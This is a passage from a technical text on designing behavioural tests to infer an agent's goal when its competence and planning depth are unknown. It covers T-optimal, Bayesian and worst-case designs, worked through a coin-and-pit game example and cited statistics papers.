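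Aletti, May and Tommasi (2012), in *KL-optimum designs*, give the divergence for data with two possible outcomes. Let u_A and u_B be β times the utility gap under each goal, and let p be the probability that an agent with goal A picks option 1. Then

K = p × (u_A − u_B) + ln[(1 + exp(u_B)) / (1 + exp(u_A))]

For an agent with goal A and β = 2 in a conflict test, u_A is 2 and p is 0.88. If an agent with goal B also had β = 2, u_B would be −2 and the formula would again give 1.52 nats. If the agent with goal B had β = 0 instead, u_B would be 0 and the formula would give 1.76 − 1.43 = 0.33 nats.

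### The best design for the running example

Goal B predicts that the program will usually leave the coin, so when the program fetches it 88% of the time, the best-fitting β_B is zero, at which an agent with goal B fetches the coin half the time. A design made up only of conflict tests therefore yields 0.33 nats per test. The other 1.2 of the original 1.52 nats came from assuming that an agent with goal B would be as rational as the true agent. De Boi and Van Soom make a similar distinction for an experimenter who measures only at the two ends of the range. An analysis with a prior on the line's height can reject a straight line there, but only because the line would have to lie at an improbable height, never because the data show a curve.

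A design with only agreement tests cannot tell the two goals apart, because an agent with goal B and β = 2 behaves exactly like the true agent in them. Mixing the two kinds of test works better than using either alone. For several mixtures, the table gives the best-fitting β_B, the evidence each kind of test provides at that β_B, and T, the average of these two amounts of evidence weighted by each kind's share of the tests.

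| Share of conflict tests | Best-fitting β_B | Conflict test (nats) | Agreement test (nats) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.328 | 0.676 | 0.328 |
| 75% | 0.12 | 0.374 | 0.516 | 0.410 |
| 71% | 0.21 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.413 |
| 67% | 0.28 | 0.444 | 0.345 | 0.411 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.561 | 0.175 | 0.368 |
| 0% | 2 | 1.523 | 0 | 0 |

The best design uses 71% conflict tests and 29% agreement tests, and yields 0.41 nats of evidence per test. Agreement tests are useful because a low β_B makes goal B fit the agent's choices better in conflict tests but worse at the pit in agreement tests. The best compromise for goal B is β_B = 0.21. At that value, an agent with goal B would fetch the coin in 45% of conflict tests and take the safe path in 65% of agreement tests, compared with 88% and 99.8% for the true agent.

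The observer now needs about eight tests to expect 3 nats, although two seemed enough when both goals had β = 2. Better two-option tests could not reduce this number much. An agent with β = 0 chooses each option with probability ½, whatever the options are, so no such test can have a discrimination value above ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Reaching 3 nats therefore takes at least five tests, however competent the true agent is.

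The same mixture protects against two other ways of making goal B fit the results. If β_B could be negative, an agent with goal B and β = −2 would behave exactly like the true agent in conflict tests, so conflict tests alone couldn't tell the two goals apart. But that agent would also walk into the pit almost every time, so once about a fifth of the tests are agreement tests, the best-fitting β_B is positive and allowing negative values doesn't change T. Allowing lapses under goal B doesn't change T either, because although lapses can raise the share of coins that an agent with goal B fetches to any level up to half, a low β can reach the same level and leave the agent better at avoiding the pit.

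### Checking that a design is optimal

Both kinds of test provide the same evidence only in the 71% row of the table. This is an instance of an equivalence theorem, which lets the observer check a design without comparing it with every other design. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (Dette, Melas and Guchenko, 2014) gives a version for the T-criterion that covers several rival models at once. López-Fidalgo and colleagues give the corresponding theorem for the KL form.

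To check whether a design is optimal, the observer fits the rival's parameters to the design and works out how much evidence each available test would provide against that fitted rival. The design is optimal if and only if no available test would provide more evidence than the design's average. In an optimal design, every test used provides exactly that average.

When the observer moves a small share of the budget to a test, T changes at a rate equal to that test's evidence minus the current average. The rival's best fit also moves a little, but near the minimum this has almost no effect on T. If some test provides more evidence than the average, moving a little of the budget to it raises T. If none does, no small change raises T, and no large change can either, because T is concave in the shares and so has no separate higher peak.

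The same check shows when a new kind of test would be worth adding. Suppose the observer could make the pit a little less bad, so that both goals favour the safe path by 2.5 instead of 3. Against an agent with goal B and β = 0.21, this milder test provides 0.429 nats. That is more than the 71/29 design's T of 0.413, so the design is no longer optimal. A design's efficiency is its T divided by the best attainable T. López-Fidalgo and colleagues proved that the efficiency is at least the design's T divided by the evidence from the best available test, which here is 0.413 / 0.429, or 96%. The best design with the milder pit has a T of 0.418, so the old design's actual efficiency is 99%, and the observer can reasonably keep the original pit.

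The observer can also find the same design by starting from the rival's parameters. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, proved for the T-criterion that the largest value the observer can guarantee by choosing the design equals the smallest upper limit the rival's parameters can place on the value of any available test. In the running example, the observer can therefore look for the β_B at which the most informative test provides the least evidence. That is 0.21, where both kinds of test give 0.413. At β_B = 0 an agreement test would give 0.676, and at β_B = 2 a conflict test would give 1.52.

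If β_B rises slightly from 0.21, the evidence from a conflict test rises at a rate of 0.433 per unit of β_B, and the evidence from an agreement test falls at 1.038. The shares of the two tests must make these changes cancel, or a different β_B would fit better. The conflict share is therefore 1.038 / (0.433 + 1.038), or 71%.

Dette and Titoff work through an example that uses measurements instead of choices. The true curve is 1 + x + x³ for x between −1 and 1, and the rival model is a straight line. The best line misses the curve by ¼ at four points, −1, −½, ½ and 1, and every T-optimal design takes all its measurements at those points. Many ways of dividing the measurements among the four are equally good, and one of them uses only three points, which is too few to estimate the cubic curve's four coefficients. Dette and Titoff found that this often happens when one model extends the other,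 so a design that is ideal for rejecting the smaller model may leave the experimenter unable to fit the larger one.

### Finding the design step by step

With only two kinds of test, an observer can try every division of the budget. With many kinds, the usual method is an iterative algorithm that Atkinson and Fedorov introduced and López-Fidalgo and colleagues adapted to the KL form. Each round has three steps:

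1. Fit the rival's parameters to the current design.
2. Find the test that provides the most evidence against the fitted rival.
3. Move a share of the budget to that test, taking it proportionally from all the others.

Suppose the observer starts with only conflict tests and in each round reassigns part of the budget to the stronger kind of test. It reassigns half in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and a fifth in the fourth. At the start the best-fitting β_B is 0, and an agreement test would give 0.676 nats against a conflict test's 0.328, so half the budget goes to agreement tests. With the budget split evenly, the best-fitting β_B is 0.52 and conflict tests are stronger. The next two rounds raise their share to 67% and then 75%, which is a little too high, and the fourth lowers it to 60%. The share of conflict tests keeps crossing its best value in smaller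 and smaller steps.

López-Fidalgo and Tommasi, in *Optimal experimental design for model selection*, give the typical conditions on the step size. The steps must shrink to zero and the sum of their squares must be finite, but the sum of the steps must be infinite, because otherwise the algorithm could stop moving before it reached the best design. Aletti and colleagues use the step that raises T the most in each round, and prove that the algorithm then converges whenever the rival's best fit is unique for every design along the way. In the running example, this rule reaches the 71/29 design in one round.

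The algorithm can still be slow. Aletti and colleagues tried it on a problem with a known solution, telling a cubic curve from a quadratic one. The efficiency bound passed 99% after 107 rounds and 99.5% after 384. When they changed only the units of the experimental setting, the bound took 430 rounds to pass 95%, although the best design was otherwise the same.

The condition that the rival have a unique best fit can fail in cases that matter for telling goals apart. Aletti and colleagues give an example with two models of a yes-or-no response. The rival predicts a probability of ½ at the setting x = 0 whatever its parameters. The best design puts every test at x = 0, where all the rival's parameter values fit equally well. Their algorithm reached this design within a few rounds and then entered a loop.

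A similar case arises in the platform game when two equally long paths lead to the exit and a coin worth 2 lies on one of them. Goal B is indifferent between the paths, so an agent with goal B picks each path half the time whatever its β, and no level of competence brings its choices closer to the true agent's. Each such test provides 0.60 nats, and the best design uses only these tests. But an algorithm that happens to set β_B to 0 would calculate that an agreement test provides 0.676 nats, and would add agreement tests by mistake. At β_B = 0.1 no other test provides more than 0.60 nats, so the design is optimal. The remedy in *KL-optimum designs* is to mix in a small share of a design that determines the rival's parameters, which makes the best fit unique.

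If the coin were worth only 1, the same test would give 0.33 nats at every β_B. That is less than 0.413, so the observer would do better with the 71/29 design.

### Changing the nominal β

Everything so far assumed that the true agent has β = 2. The next table repeats the calculation for other nominal values.

| Nominal β | Conflict tests | Agreement tests | T | Tests needed to expect 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
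| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0.063 | 48 |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0.19 | 16 |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 0.41 | 8 |
| 5 | 74% | 26% | 0.66 | 5 |

The shares barely change with β, because a lower β makes the true agent's behaviour less distinctive in both kinds of test and leaves their relative usefulness about the same. The 71/29 design has an efficiency above 99% at every β in the table.

The nominal β matters much more for the number of tests. An observer who assumes β = 2 plans eight tests, but needs 48 if the true value is 0.5. In that case, the expected evidence after eight tests is only about half a nat, which leaves the odds well below 2 to 1. An analysis that fits β for both goals would then show weak evidence, and the observer could continue testing with the same design.

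### Which goal to treat as true

To apply the criterion, the observer must also specify which goal is the true one, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. In the running example this choice makes no difference, because the goals differ only in which option they favour in conflict tests, so swapping A and B gives the same shares and the same value.

When the goals differ in strength, the best design depends on which goal is true. Suppose finishing the level matters more under goal B, so that in conflict tests goal B favours finishing by 2 while goal A still favours the coin by 1. If goal A is true with β = 2, the best design has 55% conflict tests and gives 0.46 nats per test. If goal B is true with β = 2, the best design has 74% conflict tests and gives 0.62 nats per test. Each design is about 90% efficient when the other goal is true, so an observer who chooses the wrong one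 loses about a tenth of the evidence.

*A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets* argues that T-optimality is not a natural choice when neither model is a special case of the other and the experimenter wants to know which is true. This is usually the case with rival goals. One standard fix is to compute T with each model in turn as the true one and maximise a weighted average, with weights that the experimenter chooses.

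### A wrong planning depth

An error in the nominal value can do much more damage when it concerns planning depth. Suppose the true agent has goal A and β = 1, and the observer can use only two kinds of conflict test. In a near test, the coin and the exit lie a few steps away in opposite directions, and each goal favours its own option by 1. In a far test, both lie eight steps away and are worth twice as much, so each goal favours its own option by 2. Every agent under consideration looks far enough ahead for a near test, but only an agent with a depth of 8 or more takes the rewards of a far test into account. An agent with a smaller depth picks at random in a far test.

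The best-fitting competence for goal B is again β_B = 0 in both kinds of test. A near test gives 0.111 nats, and a far test gives 0.328 nats if the agent looks far enough ahead.

| Nominal depth | Design | T if the true depth is 10 | T if the true depth is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all far tests | 0.328 | 0 |
| 5 | all near tests | 0.111 | 0.111 |

An observer who assumes a depth of 10 uses only far tests. If the true depth is 5, the program chooses at random in all of them, as an agent with goal B and β = 0 would, so the observer learns nothing about the goal from any number of tests. An observer who assumes a depth of 5 uses only near tests. If the true depth is 10, this design is 34% efficient and needs about 27 tests to reach 3 nats, when ten far tests would have been enough.

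The size of the error hardly matters. Assuming a planning depth of 8 when the true depth is 7 does as much harm as assuming 10 when it is 5, because in both cases the rewards lie beyond what the agent considers.

An observer who uses the nominal depth again in the analysis can also infer the wrong goal. Suppose the program has goal A and depth 5, and it fetches the coin in five of ten far tests. An observer who assumes that an agent with goal A has depth 10 and β = 1, but fits β_B freely, would find odds of about 77 to 1 in favour of goal B. If the observer also fitted competence under goal A, both goals would explain the data equally well, and the odds would stay even.

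The rival's planning depth can matter too. Suppose that in the running example the pit is right beside the program, while the coin and the exit in the conflict tests are many steps away. An agent with goal B, β = 2 and a short planning depth would almost always avoid the pit but choose at random in conflict tests. Agreement tests give no evidence against this agent, so if the observer allows for it, the value of the 71/29 design falls from 0.41 to 0.23. The best design then uses only conflict tests and has a value of 0.33. Agreement tests help only if the pit is about as far away as the coin and the exit.

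### Nominal values in practice

Designs with measured responses can be just as sensitive. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013), in *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs*, compare two standard models of how a response grows with a dose or concentration x. In the Michaelis–Menten model, the response starts at zero and levels off as x grows. The EMAX model adds a baseline, which shifts the whole curve up or down. The experimenter can choose x between 1 and 2, and assumes the EMAX model is true.

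The best design can change sharply with the assumed parameter values. In one example, a constant sets how quickly the response levels off. With a baseline of −½, lowering this constant from 2 to 1 raises the share of measurements at x = 1 from 4% to 62%. With a baseline of 1, the share rises only from 24.7% to 25.3%. The experimenter therefore needs some idea of the true values to tell how much a wrong guess will matter.

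Dette and colleagues then computed designs for a baseline of −¼ and checked how they would perform if the true baseline was −1 and every other parameter was right. When the levelling-off constant was between 3 and 5.5, the efficiency was below 15%, so the experimenter would need more than six times as many measurements as with the best design. When the constant was between 2 and 3, or between 5.5 and 6, the efficiency was between 15% and 40%. Fitting the rival model did not protect against this error, because the baseline belonged to the model that the experimenter assumed was true.

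An experimenter can reduce this risk by working in stages, using early results to replace the nominal values before choosing the next tests. *Impact of the Error Structure on the Design and Analysis*, a study of models of enzyme reactions, turns to these sequential designs because T-optimal designs depend on the assumed parameters. In the depth example, an observer who sees the program choosing at random in the first few far tests could switch to near ones, but would still have chosen those first tests based on a guess.

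The experimenter can also allow for several parameter values, either by averaging over them or by choosing the design that performs best in the worst case. Dette and colleagues computed a worst-case design for baselines between −1.1 and −0.2 and levelling-off constants between 2 and 6. It puts 41% of the measurements at x = 1, 20.5% at x = 1.36 and 38.5% at x = 2. When the true baseline was −1, this design was substantially more efficient than the one computed for a baseline of −¼.

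## Choosing tests by averaging over competence

An observer who does not trust any single guess about an agent's competence can instead state a prior, which gives each possible level a probability, and average over it. Statisticians call two methods of averaging "Bayesian", but the methods average different things and can recommend opposite tests.

### Averaging the evidence or averaging the predictions

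Atkinson and Fedorov suggested the older method in 1975, together with the T-criterion itself. The observer calculates a design's T separately for each level of competence the true agent might have, refitting the rival's competence every time, and then averages the results:

averaged T = Σ prior probability of level c × T(design, c)

Statisticians call a design that maximises this average "Bayesian T-optimal". *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* gives the version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

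The other method averages earlier. The observer first averages the agent's predicted choices over the prior on competence, which leaves one probability of each option under each goal. The observer then looks for the test whose outcome has the greatest mutual information with the goal:

gain = Σ P(goal) × P(option | goal) × ln [P(option | goal) / P(option)]

The sum runs over both goals and both options, and P(option) is the average over the goals. The gain is the expected fall in the observer's uncertainty, a measure that *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) credits to a 1956 paper by Lindley. It is called targeted information gain here because it counts only what the observer learns about the goal, not about competence.

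Cavagnaro and colleagues used this measure in 2010 to tell psychological models apart, in a procedure called adaptive design optimisation. *Knowing what to know* describes the cycle. The experimenter picks the stimulus with the greatest gain, records the response, updates the probabilities of the models and their parameters, and repeats. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same measure, and notes that estimating parameters only requires changing the variable of interest.

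Averaged T gives the rival goal, B, whatever competence suits it best, while targeted information gain gives it the competence that is likely under the prior. Averaged T needs no prior on the goals, but the observer has to specify which goal is true.

### A case where the two methods disagree

The depth example had two conflict tests for an agent with β = 1. The near test has a utility gap of 1. The far test has a gap of 2, but it looks like a choice between two empty routes to an agent with a planning depth below 8. Suppose the observer assigns probability 1/2 to the agent having a planning depth of at least 8.

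| | Near test | Far test |
|---|---|---|
| T if the agent sees far enough | 0.111 | 0.328 |
| T if it does not | 0.111 | 0 |
| Averaged T | 0.111 | 0.164 |
| Targeted information gain of one test | 0.111 | 0.074 |

An observer who maximises averaged T uses only far tests, and one who maximises the information gain of the next test runs a near one. The last row comes from averaging the predictions. In a far test, an agent with goal A fetches the coin 88% of the time if it sees the coin and 50% if it does not, which averages to 69%. For goal B the average is 31%. In a near test the figures are 73% and 27%, which lie further apart. (The two measures agree on the near test because an even mixture of the two goals predicts each option half the time, as the best-fitting rival with β = 0 also does.)

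Averaged T favours the far test when the prior probability that the agent sees far enough ahead exceeds 34%. The information gain from a single test favours it only above 61%, so the two criteria disagree for priors between 34% and 61%.

Here, averaged T is never highest for a mixture of near and far tests, unless the two kinds score exactly the same. The best-fitting β for goal B is 0 whatever the mixture, so both T and its average over depths are weighted sums of the evidence from each kind of test. Such a sum is greatest when the whole budget goes to one kind. In the running example, the best design mixed conflict and agreement tests because the rival's best fit changed with the design.

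Averaged T also has no ceiling. Ten far tests give 3.28 nats if the agent sees far enough and nothing if it does not, an average of 1.64, while ten near tests give 1.11 in both cases, so averaged T is higher for the far tests. But the information gain on a question with two equally likely answers cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and evidence beyond near-certainty adds almost nothing to it. An observer who follows averaged T therefore accepts a 50% risk of learning nothing about the goal in exchange for stronger evidence than necessary.

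One remedy is to average efficiencies instead of T-values, so that each depth counts equally however much evidence it allows. Far tests have efficiencies of 100% at one depth and 0% at the other, an average of 50%. Near tests have 34% and 100%, an average of 67%, so the observer would choose them. Dette and colleagues average efficiencies this way in *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* when they compare a constant with a quadratic curve.

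### Why a batch differs from a single test

The agent's planning depth does not change between tests, so the far tests share their main source of uncertainty. If the agent takes the coin in one far test, the odds for goal A become 2.2 to 1. If depth varied at random from test to test, taking the coin in a second far test would multiply the odds by 2.2 again, giving 5.0 to 1. With a fixed depth the odds reach only 3.9 to 1, because an agent that chose at random in the first test also chooses at random in the second.

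This limits the information gain from far tests. With even odds that the agent sees far enough, no number of far tests can yield more than half of ln 2, or 0.35 nats, whereas five near tests yield 0.38.

Persistence can even reverse a recommendation. Suppose the observer is 80% sure that the agent sees far enough.

| Tests | Targeted information gain |
|---|---|
| 1 near | 0.11 |
| 1 far | 0.20 |
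| 10 near | 0.54 |
| 10 far | 0.48 |
| 5 near and 5 far | 0.56 |

The far test is the better single test, but ten near tests are better than ten far ones, and an equal mixture is better than either. The mixture gives the observer strong evidence if the agent sees far and some evidence if it does not. Choosing by averaged T would still select only far tests, which score 0.26 nats each against 0.11 for near tests. An observer who can plan all ten tests together should calculate the information gain of the whole batch, because picking the best test for one trial at a time ignores how the tests overlap.

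Judging tests one at a time also undervalues agreement tests. Suppose the observer thinks β is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2 under either goal. An agreement test then has zero information gain, because both goals predict the same average behaviour, while a conflict test has a gain of 0.096 nats. If the agent takes the coin in a first conflict test, the observer's beliefs about β come to depend on the goal, because an agent with goal B that took the coin would probably be clumsy. An agreement test can now check for clumsiness, but its gain is only 0.013 nats, compared with 0.060 for another conflict test, so the observer runs another conflict test. With the same prior, an observer who maximises averaged T would give about three tests in ten to agreement tests, because that method lets goal B have whichever β fits the whole design best.

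### How many tests to plan

When the best design hardly changes with competence, averaging makes little difference to the choice of tests. The 71/29 design was more than 99% efficient at every β from 0.5 to 5, so it is nearly optimal for any prior over that range.

Averaging is riskier for choosing how many tests to run. With equal weight on β = 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, the averaged T is 0.33, which suggests that nine tests will reach 3 nats. But nine tests reach 3 nats on average only when β is 2 or 5. At β = 1 they give 1.7 nats, and at β = 0.5 about 0.6. The competent agents raise the average, so it underestimates how many tests the clumsy agents need. Averaging the number of tests each agent needs would give 19.

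Clinical statisticians avoid part of this problem by averaging the probability of success. *Bayesian Design of Experiments in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Golchi and Hagar, 2025) describes how a planner draws parameter values from a design prior, simulates an experiment for each, and reports the share of experiments whose analysis reaches the required threshold. A few very informative cases cannot inflate this share, called assurance, because each simulated experiment counts at most once.

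The simulations are slow, so Golchi and Hagar use a large-sample approximation. Under it, the nuisance parameters affect the experiment's power only through a single scale factor, which measures how much the estimate varies. They simulate this factor for a set of parameter values, train a regression-tree model to predict it for other values, and average a simple power formula over the design prior. The approximation needs samples large enough for estimates to follow a normal distribution, so a plan of nine yes-or-no choices would be too small for it.

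### Computing an averaged design

In practice, the observer replaces a continuous prior on competence with a finite list of values and weights. Dette and colleagues show in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* that the averaged criterion then has the same form as an ordinary T-criterion with many pairs of models to compare. Each value on the list acts as a separate true model, and the observer has to fit the rival to each one. With four values of β in the running example, the observer would need four fits for every design considered.

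The number of fits grows quickly with the number of nuisance parameters. Dette and colleagues give an example with four dose–response curves from planning a clinical trial. They treat only the fourth curve as uncertain and allow three values for each of its four parameters, which makes 81 combinations. Comparing each combination with the other three curves takes 243 fits, and comparing those three curves with one another brings the total to 246. An earlier algorithm could handle the original six comparisons among the four curves but failed on this larger problem.

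The algorithm of Atkinson and Fedorov keeps a small share of the budget on tests it added early, so the design becomes cluttered. Dette and colleagues separate the choice of tests from the division of the budget:

1. Fit the rival to the current design once for each value in the prior, and calculate the averaged evidence that every available test would give.
2. Add to the design every test where this evidence has a local peak.
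3. Find the best division of the budget among the tests now in the design, and drop those that receive nothing.

They prove that repeating these steps leads to the optimal design. They offer two methods for step 3. One approximates the problem by a quadratic function, which standard software can maximise, and the other repeatedly moves budget from the test with the least evidence to the one with the most. With the quadratic method, the problem with 246 comparisons took at most 7.8 seconds on an ordinary computer.

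The designs also spread over more doses as the prior widens. With no uncertainty, the best design in the dose–response example uses four doses (0, 79, 241 and 500). With the widest prior tested, it uses six (0, 90, 130, 170, 220 and 500), though only 2% of patients receive the 170 dose. Averaging can therefore produce a more varied set of tests, as long as the best test changes gradually with the unknown parameters. It doesn't change gradually in the depth example, where the far test is either the best available or worthless.

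### What a wide prior costs

A simulation in *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* shows that a wide prior can produce a lopsided design, even though it seems the cautious choice for an observer who knows little. The experimenter wants to know whether a response is constant or follows a quadratic curve as a setting x goes from −1 to 1. The nuisance parameter is the ratio of the curve's slope to its curvature. Dette and colleagues computed two Bayesian designs for 60 measurements, one with a uniform prior on the ratio from −1 to 1 and one with a uniform prior from −3 to 3, and compared both with an evenly spaced design.

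- Narrow prior: 18 measurements at −1, 24 at 0 and 18 at 1.
- Wide prior: 29 at −1, 2 at 0 and 29 at 1.
- Even spacing: 6 at each of ten points.

Most ratios in the wide prior give curves that are mostly slope, and a slope is easiest to detect at the two ends. The design for the wide prior therefore places almost no observations in the middle, where a curve without a slope could be detected. The table gives each design's efficiency for three true ratios, calculated from the T-criterion.

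| True ratio | Narrow prior | Wide prior | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no slope) | 96% | 13% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 45% | 38% |
| 3 | 63% | 97% | 42% |

Both priors include a ratio of zero, yet the design for the wide prior has an efficiency of only 13% there.

Dette and colleagues simulated 250,000 experiments with a true ratio of 0.5 and tested for a constant response at the 5% level. Both Bayesian designs detected the curve more often than even spacing, and the narrow-prior design did better than the wide-prior one. They then held the slope at ⅛ and varied the curvature, so that the true ratio sometimes fell outside both priors. The narrow-prior design was better than even spacing throughout. The wide-prior design was the best of the three when the curvature was 0.1 or less, where the slope dominates, but worse than even spacing when the curvature exceeded 0.3. A prior that excluded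 the true ratio did little harm here, because the narrow-prior design still had a reasonable number of measurements at all three points.

They also replaced a tenth of the errors with draws from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces extreme values. All three designs lost power. When the response was constant, tests using the evenly spaced design now rejected constancy too often, while tests using the Bayesian designs rejected it slightly too rarely.

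An observer who uses an averaging method to design a goal-inference test should inspect the resulting design. The observer can calculate its efficiency at each level of competence in the prior, as in the table, and look for levels where efficiency is close to zero.

### Information gain over a whole sequence of tests

Targeted information gain is harder to compute than averaged T when there are many nuisance parameters, because the observer has to average the predictions over all of them for each possible outcome. Several recent papers address this difficulty. *Bayesian adaptive design for neural recruitment curves* (2026) calls the measure focused expected information gain. It estimates the averaged prediction from random draws of all the parameters, giving more weight to draws whose parameters of interest are close to the value in question. With two goals, the observer can group the draws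 by goal. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) selects which combinations of the data to observe, including the case where they should be informative about one quantity regardless of a nuisance parameter.

Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, optimise the gain of a whole sequence of tests, which avoids judging tests one at a time. They train a neural network that takes the results so far and returns the next setting. As the training score, they use a lower bound on the targeted gain, which they prove and which a computer can calculate. For each simulated experiment, the computer fixes the target parameters at their true values and averages the probability of the results over many random values of the nuisance parameters. It divides this by the average probability of the same results over many random values of all the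 parameters. The average logarithm of this ratio never exceeds the true gain, and approaches it as the number of random values grows.

One of their tests simulates a reactor in which microbes grow on a nutrient. The targets are two constants of the growth law, and the nuisance parameters are the initial amount of microbes and the measurement noise. The network chooses the feed rate for each of 14 hours. Over 5,000 simulated runs, its estimates of the growth constants had errors about 30% smaller than those from the best fixed schedule. In ten of the runs, misleading early measurements led the network to stop feeding, and the estimates were poor.

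In another test, the network has to learn how fast a patient absorbs a drug, and the nuisance parameters include how fast the patient clears it. The network was rewarded only for information about absorption, but the best time to measure absorption depends on clearance, so after a first dose it gives the next one earlier to patients who clear the drug quickly. An adaptive design could likewise adjust to an agent's competence without treating it as a target, by switching from far tests to near ones.

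The nuisance parameters in these runs came from the same prior that the network was trained on, so the results show how well the method works when the prior is right.

### When the prior on competence is wrong

Targeted information gain can never be negative, so on average, by the observer's own prior, every test helps or does no harm. The agent being tested, however, has one particular competence, which may be unusual under the prior. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, ask what happens to the observer's beliefs in that case. They define the real gain, r*, as the expected change in the log-probability that the observer gives to the true answer:

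r* = average of ln [P(choice | true goal) / P(choice)] over the choices the real agent makes

If the observer has no nuisance parameters, the prediction under the true goal is correct, so r* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and cannot be negative. With nuisance parameters, r* can be negative, which means the observer would have been better off without the data. Sloman and colleagues call this negative interference.

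Suppose an agent has goal A and a β of 0.2, but the observer is certain that β is 2 and runs one conflict test. The agent takes the coin 55% of the time, which raises the observer's probability for goal A from 50% to 88%. The other 45% of the time, that probability falls to 12%. The average log-probability of the true goal changes by 0.55 × ln(0.88/0.5) + 0.45 × ln(0.12/0.5), or −0.33 nats.

Sloman and colleagues split r* into two parts to show where the loss comes from:

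r* = (error of the overall prediction) − (error of the prediction under the true goal)

Each error is the divergence between the agent's real behaviour and the observer's prediction. The overall prediction is 50% for each option, which is almost right for an agent that takes the coin 55% of the time, so its error is 0.005 nats. The prediction under goal A is 88% for the coin, and its error is 0.339 nats. The observer loses information about the goal because the prediction under the true goal is less accurate than the overall prediction.

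#### The three theorems

With two goals, the first theorem limits r* to at most the probability of the wrong goal times the average log-likelihood ratio per test. If that average favours the wrong goal, negative interference is certain. In the example above, the average favours the true goal by 0.2 nats per test, so the theorem does not guarantee negative interference, and the loss is temporary. The observer's confidence swings too far after each choice, but over many tests the odds still move towards goal A.

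The loss can also be permanent. Suppose the jump in the earlier example, where failure leads to the exit, fails 60% of the time instead of 30%. An agent with goal A and β = 2 then gets the coin in only 35% of tests. An observer who records only where the agent ends up, and assumes that jumps never fail, shifts the log odds towards goal B by an average of 0.59 nats per test. After ten tests, the typical odds are about 370 to 1 for the wrong goal.

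The second theorem gives conditions under which r* has no lower limit. Under these conditions, for any finite number of tests, some distribution of the nuisance parameters misleads the observer so badly that the remaining tests cannot correct the error. In the paper's example, a measured response equals θx₁ + ψx₂ plus noise, and the experimenter wants to know θ. If ψ is much larger than expected, the experimenter attributes its effect to θ, and the error grows without limit as ψ does. Choices between two options are safer, because at worst the agent always picks the option that the observer finds more surprising. An observer who starts with even odds and assumes β = 2 can lose at most 1.43 nats on the first conflict test.

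Sloman and colleagues' third theorem is that a better prior on the nuisance parameters reduces the problem. They mix the observer's prior with the true distribution and show that a lower bound on the error under the true goal falls as the share of the truth rises, provided that there was already negative interference. The error itself also falls, because the divergence is a convex function of the prediction and reaches zero when the prior is entirely correct. An observer who learns about the agent's competence is therefore less likely to be misled about its goal.

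#### How often it happens

Sloman and colleagues measured how often negative interference occurred in three simulated problems. For each problem, they drew 10,000 sets of true parameters from the observer's prior.

| Problem | Target | Share of cases with negative interference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with correlated inputs | One coefficient out of four | 42% |
| Choices that reveal a preference | The strength of the preference | 25% |
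| Gaussian process, a flexible model of curves | One of two length scales | 58% |

In the first two problems the observer used the test with the greatest targeted information gain. The last figure is the least reliable because the simulation had to estimate r* from random samples, and the errors were probably larger there.

The prior correctly described the population the cases came from. Negative interference was still common, because a single case can lie far from the centre of a correct prior. The problem with choices is the closest to goal inference, since its target could be a person's stable preference and its nuisance parameter could be how accurately the person perceives the options. On that reading, even in this problem a quarter of the simulated people would have misled the observer.

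More tests of the same kind do not always help. Sloman and colleagues point out that if a test gives no information about the nuisance parameters, the prediction under the true goal stays as wrong as before, while the overall prediction usually improves. The gap between the two errors then widens, and interference can grow as data accumulate. This fits the earlier finding in *Knowing what to know* that adaptive experiments made the bias from a wrong prior worse. In that paper, however, adaptive experiments beat the alternatives even with a wrong prior when the goal was to estimate the parameters of a known model. Estimating the parameters also corrects the prior, but an experimenter who only wants to identify the model may choose tests that leave the parameters uncertain.

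#### The proposed remedy

Sloman and colleagues define a second quantity for choosing tests, the expected likelihood information gain. It measures how much information a test would give about the nuisance parameters if the observer knew the target, and it equals the total information gain minus the targeted gain. In the running example, with β equally likely to be 0.2 or 2, a conflict test gives 0.096 nats about the goal and 0.071 about β, while an agreement test gives none about the goal and 0.135 about β.

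In all three of their simulated problems, the best tests for learning about the target were poor for learning about the nuisance parameters. In the linear model, for example, the experimenter learns most about the target coefficient by making its input large and the other inputs small, which makes the other coefficients hard to estimate.

They suggest that the observer switch between the two quantities depending on how serious the threat of interference seems. One simple rule would be to pick a test for the nuisance parameters at random some fixed share of the time. Another would measure competence whenever a cautious estimate of the targeted gain is low. They did not simulate either rule, so it is unknown how much of the 25% to 58% either would remove.

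## Choosing tests for the worst case of competence

An observer who knows too little about an agent to put a prior on its competence may still be willing to set limits, such as a β between 0.5 and 5. A worst-case, or maximin, design is the one whose lowest performance within those limits is highest. Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a version of the T-criterion along these lines in 1975, but when Dette and colleagues studied it in *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* in 2013, they knew of no rigorous or numerical results.

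### The lowest evidence

The simplest version, raw maximin, looks for the design with the highest guaranteed evidence:

guaranteed T = minimum over competence c in the range of T(design, c)

T already includes a minimum over the competence paired with the rival goal, which is set to the best-fitting value. The new minimum is over the true agent's competence.

The criterion cannot rank designs if the range includes β = 0. An agent with β = 0 picks at random regardless of its goal, so every design has a guaranteed T of zero.

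Leaving out β = 0 lets the criterion rank designs again, but the ranking may still depend on only one level of competence. In the running example, raising the true agent's β never lowers T for any mixture of conflict and agreement tests. With a range from 0.5 to 5, the minimum is therefore always at 0.5, and raw maximin returns the design for a nominal β of 0.5, with 73% conflict tests. Dette, Haines and Imhof (2003) warn in *Maximin and Bayesian optimal designs for regression models* that if one parameter value yields the least information under every design, raw maximin always returns the locally optimal design for that value.

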